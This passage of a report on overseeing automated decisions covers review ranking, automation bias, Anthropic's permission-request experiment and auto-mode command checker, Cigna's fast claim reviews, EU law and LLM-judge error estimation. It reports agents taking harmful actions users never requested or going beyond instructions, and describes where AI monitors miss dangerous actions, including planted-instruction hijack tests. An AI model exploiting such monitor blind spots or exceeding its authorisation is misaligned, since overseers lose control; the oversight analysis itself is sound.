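| Minutes per review, *L* | 30 | 2 | 5 |
| Harm prevented per minute, ignoring reversibility | $20 | $27 | $32 |
| Share of harm that would remain, *u* | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
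| Harm prevented per minute | $16 | $24 | $3 |

Payments that might go to a fraudster's account are reviewed before hospital bills because money sent to a fraudster is seldom recovered. If reversibility didn't matter, hospital bills would come first, since errors in them are common and easy to spot. But the insurer pays the same hospitals every week and can deduct an overpayment from the next payment, so reviewing those bills later works nearly as well.

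The manager then works down the list until the time runs out. The bank account changes take 1,800 of the 6,000 minutes. The other 4,200 are enough for 140 of the 200 refused operations, and the hospital bills get no prior review. This prevents about $111,000 of harm a day. A manager who started with the operations, because an error there does the most harm, would spend all the time on them and prevent $96,000. One who started with the hospital bills, because they have the highest error rate, would review only those and prevent $19,000.

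In the last case on the list, an extra hour spent reviewing refused operations would prevent $960 of harm, far more than an hour of a reviewer's time costs. Reading the remaining 60 operations each day would take five more reviewers and prevent almost $29,000 of harm a day.

*H* is usually the least reliable number in such a table. An insurer that counts only its own costs will set the harm of a wrong refusal near zero, and its reviewers will then spend their time on decisions that could lose the insurer money. Some harms shouldn't be ranked in dollars, so an organisation may want to require review before certain decisions take effect, whatever their score. The error rates should come from audits of each kind of case, and the detection rates from tests of the reviewers.

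*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has similar criteria for AI agents. It recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and requiring fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. An audit has to establish that reliability, because even an unreliable agent will have no rejected actions on its record if its user approves everything.

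### When the model is confidently wrong

A common shortcut is to send reviewers the cases where the model's own confidence score is low. Yorke tested such a rule on the parliamentary questions that GPT-4o had sorted by topic, flagging an answer for human review if its score was below 0.99. The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at a chosen point in its output. The table compares the standard setup with one where the model reasoned step by step before answering. The last row is calculated from the other rows and counts any disagreement with the human coders as a wrong answer.

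| | Standard setup | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy, all answers | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy, unflagged answers | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Share of wrong answers flagged | about 65% | about 2% |

In the standard setup, the rule worked fairly well. Reviewers would have seen about two-thirds of the wrong answers by reading a third of the total. With step-by-step reasoning, the scores were close to 1 for almost every answer, right or wrong, so reviewers would have seen hardly any of the wrong ones. Across all eight configurations, the same threshold flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers. In a system that makes 50,000 decisions a day, it would send between 450 and 20,500 cases to a team that can read 2,400.

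Yorke points out that when a model reasons before answering, the score may be taken before the model has settled on its answer, so it may not measure confidence in that answer. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But an organisation could easily build the same fault into its own system, and a nearly empty review queue would then wrongly suggest that few decisions needed checking. The study also had no human reviewers, so it shows which cases reviewers would have received but not what they would have done with them.

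Even an accurate confidence score can only flag errors in cases where the model is uncertain. If an employer reports the wrong wage, for example, a model can apply the rule to that wage with complete confidence. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (EDPS, 2025) also warns against assuming that systems will refer unusual cases to a person. A system may register its uncertainty and continue anyway, unless someone has built a way for it to pause and refer the case.

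An organisation can use the random sample it already audits to check whether the score is useful. It sorts the audited cases by score and compares the error rates of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. If the rates hardly differ, the score is no use for choosing cases. Otherwise, the measured error rate for each range of scores can serve as *p* in the ranking. The organisation needs to repeat the check whenever the model or its instructions change. Signs of trouble that don't depend on the model's assessment are also worth using, such as two databases that list different incomes for the same applicant.

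### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes with less scrutiny than it deserves. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms. People fail to act because the system gave no warning, or they follow its advice even though the evidence in front of them contradicts it.

Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

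Explaining the system's reasoning to reviewers is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In another experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation. Other research found that explanations reduced automation bias when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check. An explanation that merely sounds sensible probably makes a wrong answer more convincing.

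Review also gets worse over a working day as people tire. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which an AI agent keeps asking for permission while its user is trying to get a job done, and after a while the user stops reading the requests. They suggest that if a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains agents on them, hurried approvals could reward the agents for plans that are easy to skim.

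Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who review work instead of doing it gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. Bainbridge (1983) made the same argument about industrial control rooms, where operators had to take over from the automatic system only when something difficult had gone wrong. The argument is plausible for AI too, but the direct evidence is weaker than it is for a loss of attention. Much of it comes from users' own reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays.

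Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become more reluctant to report a find.

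The effect also occurs among professionals doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

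These percentages come from visual searches and may not carry over to reading benefit files. But if the pattern holds, *d* falls as a system improves, so the number of missed errors falls more slowly than the error rate. A test in which half the cases contain errors would also overstate how well reviewers do at work. The pattern is another reason to rank cases before review, because reviewers encounter errors more often in a set with a 5% error rate than in a random selection at 0.5%.

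### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user for permission before it ran a command. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these requests, by default for most subscribers, with an automated checker called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the two approaches and measured how often people stop a dangerous action when they have to approve an agent's steps one by one.

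A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

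The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the checker blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the checker allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these numbers.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
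| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review commands after the checker would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. If the testers and the checker had missed commands independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands the checker missed, rather than 6. The commands the checker missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

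Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time. Those who had already answered at least 50 requests stopped it about 5% of the time, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared, and testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 requests. Fatigue is still the most natural explanation for the decline, but even the early rate was very low.

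The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. But they knew they were being watched and the commands were plainly dangerous, both of which should have made the task easier. The experiment is good evidence that repeated permission requests are a weak safeguard, but it can't be used to estimate the detection rate of a claims reviewer, whose whole job is to review and who has 3 minutes for each case. The results omit how often the checker blocked harmless commands, which makes its high detection rate hard to judge. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because the change lets its agent work longer without interruption.

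Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

In normal use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's individual permission requests and 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. These rates alone don't show how carefully people review. If 0.5% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected only to those would approve 99.5% of all requests, and people may reject a plan simply because they would prefer another approach. Still, a plan at least gives the user something to think about. Many users try to avoid the individual requests. By June 2026, 62% had at some point switched permission checks off or told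 the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This fits the ranking above, under which people review only the few cases where an error would do great and lasting harm.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Reviewers can also fail because their employer doesn't give them enough time to read the cases. In March 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents. At that rate, 300,000 requests take about 100 hours to review, compared with 15,000 hours at 3 minutes each.

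The refusals came from a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match preset criteria, and a doctor could then reject them on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Patients who later sued allege that the doctors signed off on hundreds or thousands of refusals at a time. Many states require by law that an insurer's doctors review claims before the insurer refuses them on medical grounds.

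Cigna disputes this account. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes the company's reply that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm" and speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments. Cigna says nobody is denied care, because the review happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even if it refuses the claim. It also says Medicare's administrators and other insurers have long used similar reviews. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

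A doctor's signature after 1.2 seconds adds no information about whether a refusal was right. A simple matching rule may well be accurate for cheap tests, though nobody has published an error rate for these refusals. The rule's simplicity doesn't show whether a doctor reviewed them. If the rule was reliable, Cigna could have audited a sample and said openly that software made the decisions.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and the court has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had testified that every PxDx refusal produces a particular letter and that these three plaintiffs' files contained none, and they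 had no evidence to the contrary. Courthouse News reports that the judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

Drozd let other claims continue, including one that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors controlled PxDx and therefore made the decisions. According to Hilton, Drozd replied that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" contradicted the plain wording of the plan. At that stage a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna had acted as they say.

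One more plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Under the schedule in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they were due to ask the court on 29 October to let them represent other patients, and Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

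*Fewer and larger questions* give reviewers a reason to think. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent should finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions side by side. The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but nobody has shown that people catch more dangerous steps this way. Reviewers can miss one bad step in a long plan, and experienced developers tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan says. The organisation therefore needs software that compares the agent's actions with the approved plan. The cases in a batch also have to be related, because signing a thousand unrelated refusals at once affects more people without giving the reviewer more reason to think.

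As in audits, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the system's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accept AI advice, including asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for a meal, so the stakes were low.

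If this extra step raises the time per case from 3 minutes to 5, the team's capacity drops from 2,400 cases a day to 1,440. To catch as many errors as before, reviewers have to raise their detection rate by two-thirds, for example from 30% to 50%. That is possible where they mostly follow the system, but not where they already catch 80% of errors. The method therefore suits the highest-ranked cases, and it can also be used occasionally to test how much the system's answers sway reviewers.

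A *quota on cases per hour* stops reviewers from rushing. US rules have long limited laboratory staff who examine Pap smears for signs of cancer to 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours. This precedent doesn't prove that quotas work. The best evidence on time pressure is still the finding that patent examiners granted more applications when they had less time for each. The quota has to be a maximum. The EDPS reports that staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment from people on welfare, had targets for how many debt notices they issued, and that many approved the notices without a proper review.

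Mitchell and colleagues propose that managers also watch for review times that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers who know about it can leave a file open while doing something else.

*Rotation and breaks* address fatigue. EU aviation rules, for example, normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing before a break from the screen. If long sessions caused the decline among Anthropic's testers, stopping earlier would have kept detection closer to 17% than 5%. That improvement would be worthwhile, but the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even when fresh, so changing their task is more important than giving them breaks.

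*Seeded cases* are the most useful remedy because they also measure the problem. At airports, software projects images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. A claims department can do the same with copies of old cases that auditors found were decided wrongly. It has to mark the copies so that they never affect a real person. It should also choose errors of realistic difficulty, or reviewers who catch only obvious errors will look better than they are.

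Suppose the twenty reviewers get 100 seeded cases a week and catch 80. Their detection rate is about 80%, give or take 8 percentage points. Reviewing these cases takes 5 of the team's 600 weekly hours. Each reviewer sees only five of them a week, so measuring one person's rate that precisely takes about 20 weeks. Managers shouldn't judge anyone on one bad week, but they can order a break or more training after a run of misses.

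Seeding may also improve detection by making errors less rare. If 0.5% of the 12,000 weekly reviews contain a real error, 100 seeded cases raise the share to 1.3%. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people kept missing rare targets despite several attempts to change their habits. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped, and the benefit lasted when targets became rare again. But the practice worked by making people readier to report a target, so false alarms will probably increase somewhat.

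Reviewers also need real authority to overrule the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had too many clients and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes for fear of scrutiny from above, according to the EDPS. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody should review decisions they benefit from approving.

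Authority does little good if reviewers use it badly. Green cites evidence that judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to too many detentions. This problem is worse when errors are rare. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors and wrongly object to 1% of correct decisions. The table shows what they would do with 2,400 cases.

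| Error rate among reviewed cases | Errors corrected | Correct decisions wrongly overruled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 24 |
| 5% | 96 | 23 |

These fairly good reviewers repair four times as many decisions as they spoil when their cases are well chosen, but they would spoil more than they repair if the cases were chosen at random. An organisation should therefore have a second reviewer check a sample of the overrides as well as a sample of the approvals.

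### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article, partly to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

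Although Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation can't avoid it by adding a person who signs everything if the software's output largely determines the result. This follows from a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on 7 December 2023 about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

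The judgment doesn't say how to measure this reliance. Green notes that guidance from European regulators treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. Agreement is a poor test for the same reason a 97% approval rate is. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That could mean they trusted it blindly or that it was usually right. Seeded cases with wrong recommendations would distinguish the two.

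Article 14 of the AI Act is more demanding. It requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These requirements, like the Act's logging duties, were due to start on 2 August 2026 but may be postponed, for many uses until December 2027.

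Neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a required detection rate. An insurer could give its twenty reviewers excellent training and full authority but only 8.6 seconds per case. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight, probably after the harm had occurred.

Green objects to the whole approach of relying on human review. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and related documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require oversight to be "meaningful". He found that most research contradicts their shared assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm. The rules also make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system, on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes. When the system fails,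 front-line staff who had little power over it are blamed instead of the leaders who chose it.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The court required a written list of the program's known weaknesses and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if a score may only support conclusions a judge would reach anyway, there is no reason to use it.

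Some evidence points the other way. Green himself cites a study of a Pennsylvania child welfare office where staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Most of his evidence concerns risk scores from before 2022, although Anthropic's results suggest people are no better at supervising newer systems. Removing reviewers without changing anything else would let through any errors they now catch, so Green doesn't recommend it.

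He proposes instead that an agency should have to justify a system in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and that the public should be able to review and reject that justification. An organisation that makes thousands of decisions a day can produce this evidence fairly easily. Before launch, it can test its reviewers on cases with planted errors, at the pace and error rate they will face in practice, and publish the share of errors they catch. If they catch 14%, the system has to be safe enough to run with almost no human review.

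## Using software to check decisions

Twenty reviewers can read 2,400 of the 50,000 daily decisions in the running example, but a program can read them all. An *automated checker* is software, often another AI model, that examines an AI system's decisions. It can block a decision, send it to a person or count it as a probable error. Checkers make mistakes too, so the number of decisions they flag needs correcting before it can serve as an estimate of the number of errors.

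### What each kind of checker can see

The simplest checker is a fixed rule, such as one that stops any payment above the policy's limit. It costs almost nothing to run and an auditor can read it, but it catches only the mistakes that somebody anticipated. In Michigan, a rule could have held back every fraud finding that rested on 13 identical weekly wages, though it would also have held back some findings about people with steady salaries.

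*Reconciliation* compares totals that should match. If a system received 50,000 claims, paid 31,000, refused 17,500 and left 1,400 open, then 100 claims are missing. Reconciliation can't detect a wrong refusal, because the totals still match.

A second AI model can grade every decision against the written policy. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes models that judge only the material they are given from models that run their own checks. Running checks can give a model more information, but it costs more and requires access to other systems, where the model may do damage.

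| Checker | What it examines | Example of an error it can catch | Example of an error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Particular fields in one decision | Payment above the limit | Anything without a rule |
| Reconciliation | Totals from two records | Lost or duplicated claim | Wrong refusal |
| AI model given the file | The decision, its inputs and the policy | Misread rule | Plausible but false wage entry |
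| AI agent that investigates | The file and other sources it can reach | Wage entry that tax records contradict | Fact that no available source records |

### Correcting the checker's count

Suppose an AI checker flags 3% of the 50,000 decisions. Tests on cases with known answers show that it catches 80% of errors and correctly passes 98% of sound decisions. Let *r* be the share it flags, *d* its detection rate and *s* the share of sound decisions it passes. The earlier correction for reviewers' false accusations works here too, with 1 − *s* in place of *f*:

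*p* = (*r* + *s* − 1)/(*d* + *s* − 1) = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.98 − 1) ≈ 1.3%.

Statisticians know this formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on disease screening. The table shows the numbers of decisions behind it.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 513 | 128 | 641 |
| Sound decisions | 987 | 48,372 | 49,359 |
| Total | 1,500 | 48,500 | 50,000 |

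Only about a third of the flags are real errors, because sound decisions are so common that wrongly flagging just 2% of them produces more flags than there are errors. The flags are still useful for choosing what people read. Reviewing all 1,500 would take 75 of the team's 120 daily hours, and reviewers who recognise 80% of errors would find about 410. If they read 2,400 random decisions instead, they would find about 25.

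The result is much less reliable as a measure of the error rate. If the checker really passes 97% of sound decisions, every flag is a false alarm and the error rate is zero. If it passes 99%, the error rate is 2.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that accounts for this uncertainty. If the organisation tested the checker on 100 known errors and 1,000 sound decisions, the formula gives a margin of about ±1.1 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 0.2% to 2.4%.

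Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the test on sound decisions. Testing 10,000 sound decisions would shrink the margin to about ±0.4 points, while testing more known errors would hardly reduce it. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend running a small pilot test first to work out how many cases of each kind to label.

The denominator, 0.78 here, measures how well the checker separates errors from sound decisions. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses. Any mistake in the tested rates is divided by it, so a weak checker magnifies the mistake. The value also depends on which model's decisions the checker examines. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test on biology questions in which the same checker scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. When Fiedler used one model's test results to correct both models' scores,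 one comparison ranked the worse model first with high confidence. An organisation that replaces its claims model therefore has to test the checker again on the new model's decisions.

### Combining a human sample with machine labels

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids the need to know *d* and *s*. The method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Reviewers judge a small random sample, the checker judges everything, and the disagreement between them in the sample corrects the checker's count for the rest:

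estimate = share flagged outside the sample + (share of errors that reviewers find in the sample − share flagged in the sample).

Suppose reviewers find 34 errors in a random sample of 2,400 decisions (1.42%), and the checker flags 78 of the same decisions (3.25%) but 3% of the others. The estimated error rate is 3.00% + 1.42% − 3.25%, or 1.17%. This is lower than the reviewers' figure because the sample happened to contain a higher share of flagged decisions than the rest, and so probably a higher share of errors too. The estimate is unbiased however bad the checker is, as long as the sample is random and the reviewers are right.

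An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. When most flags are false alarms, the adjustment adds more noise than it removes. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, deals with this by multiplying the adjustment by a number, λ:

estimate = 1.42% + λ × (3.00% − 3.25%).

If λ is 0, the checker has no influence, and if λ is 1, this is the original method. In the example, the best value is about 0.32, which gives an estimate of 1.34%. With λ chosen this way, the estimate is essentially never less precise than one from the human sample alone.

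The table compares the methods on the example, using the variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Each row uses the same 2,400 human reviews.

| Method | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human sample alone | ±0.45 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±0.78 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | ±0.61 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | ±0.39 |

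Two of the three methods are worse than ignoring the checker. The best one makes 2,400 reviews as informative as about 3,200, which is a modest gain from 50,000 machine verdicts. Lee and colleagues found an advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction that the table doesn't show. It stays unbiased when errors become more or less common after the human labelling, provided *d* and *s* don't change. Prediction-powered inference needs a fresh random sample when that happens.

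Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the checker is no more accurate than the system it checks. This limit applies to the checker in the example, because 97.8% of its verdicts are right, compared with 98.7% of the system's decisions. If it passed 99.8% of sound decisions instead of 98%, it would be more accurate than the system, and 2,400 reviews would be as informative as about 6,600 without the checker. Reducing false alarms is therefore the best way to improve a checker used to measure a low error rate.

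Dorner and colleagues also warn against judging a checker by how often it agrees with people. A checker that never flagged anything would agree with reviewers on 98.7% of these decisions, but it would put the error rate at zero.

### Daily measurement at Pinterest

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses an AI model to label large samples of its content every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had been running for more than a year. The system estimates the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy, so widely seen items count for more. The estimate covers harmful content that moderation missed. It correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so relying on reports would have produced different results.

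Pinterest is more likely to sample items that many people viewed and items that its moderation models gave a high risk score. As in any importance sampling, the calculation corrects for these unequal chances. In three policy areas, using the risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because they affect only which items Pinterest samples and are never used as labels. Pinterest can also break down the same sample by country, age of content or part of the site.

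The labels come from a model that examines images and text, using instructions that policy experts have reviewed. Before Pinterest starts measuring a policy area, the model must reach a set standard on a *gold set*, a collection of items that the experts have labelled. After that, people check a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest periodically retests the model on new gold sets. In internal tests, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy.

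Labelling takes about a fifteenth of the time that human review took and costs less than a tenth as much, so Pinterest can measure daily instead of monthly or quarterly. With daily samples of 10,000 to 100,000 items, depending on the policy area, it can usually detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average, relative to its normal level.

These savings go well beyond the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved, because Pinterest monitors the model's errors but doesn't normally correct for them. That is risky when violations are rare, because false alarms can then greatly inflate the measured rate, just as reviewers' false accusations do. Pinterest can still see trends if the exaggeration is constant, but a change in the model's false alarms would look like a change in the content. Outsiders can't judge how serious this is, because Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential.

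Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas, daily fluctuations come less from sampling than from labelling quality and shifts in topic. In those areas, better instructions and more human checks help more than a larger sample of machine labels.

### Anthropic's command checker

Unlike Pinterest's model, which only measures, the checker that replaced most permission requests in Claude Code can also block commands. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the checker caught 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its design as of March 2026.

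The first check uses fixed rules, which allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project, which the user can review later. An AI model checks shell commands, requests to outside services and other actions that could do real harm. It first quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action, reasoning step by step, and may allow it.

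The model checks whether an action could do serious damage and, if so, whether the user authorised it. Its rules cover actions such as irreversible deletion, sending private data elsewhere and skipping a review on shared systems. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that it judges the actions rather than the agent's arguments for them. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

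The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, and both together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

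Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistaken. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in every 10,000 actions the checker will stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. Anthropic can tolerate this because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a mistaken block. An insurer can tolerate far fewer mistakes if it has to pay someone to spend 3 minutes reviewing each flag, or if a flag makes a patient wait.

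| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| March: 52 real cases | 17% |
| March: 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| August: commands from the tester experiment | 11% |
| August: attacks by Apollo Research, before changes | 12% |
| August: attacks by Apollo Research, after changes | 7% |

Only the last two rows show a change on comparable tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the checker more information about the systems it protects. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic's August results don't include a new false alarm rate, so the checker may have become better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, or it may block more of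 both.

Another August test provides almost no evidence about how well the checker works. None of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models with planted instructions succeeded while the checker was on, but the models resisted nearly all attempts without it too, with only 0.09% succeeding on average.

### Shared blind spots

The studies of correlated errors found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and a checker is least useful on those mistakes. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested whether a strong model could recognise which answers had been improved using user feedback. The strong model preferred the improved version 80.8% of the time when a much weaker model had written the answers, but only 54.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing, when the writer was a model closer to its own ability. It also had difficulty seeing problems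 that this second model had failed to fix without feedback.

Adding more AI models as checkers helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different families reduces this overlap, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that a shared blind spot remained. A fixed rule or a comparison with tax records may be a better second check than another model, because it fails for different reasons.

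### When either model is updated

Suppliers replace models every few months, and a checker with the same instructions may then behave very differently. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had AI models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 between two versions of Google's Gemini. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that all five updates tested changed how severely the model graded, but not in a consistent direction.

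Far smaller changes can make an estimate badly wrong. If an update causes the checker to wrongly flag 3% of sound decisions instead of 2%, the total number of decisions it flags will rise from 1,500 a day to about 1,990. An organisation that still uses the old test results will calculate an error rate of 2.5% instead of 1.3%, even though the claims system is as accurate as before.

Software that checks a system's decisions can also become less accurate when that system is updated. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained checkers on mathematics answers from older, weaker models and then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell by between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points. Checkers trained on the newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate than those trained on the older ones.

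When the number of flags jumps, the organisation needs to know whether the checker or the system it checks has changed. It can keep a fixed set of old decisions with human labels and rerun the checker on them. If the flags on those decisions have changed, the cause is the checker. Otherwise, the cause is probably the system or the mix of cases. The organisation should also ask the supplier for a fixed model version where possible, and run the old and new versions side by side before switching.

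### Tasks that are hard to judge

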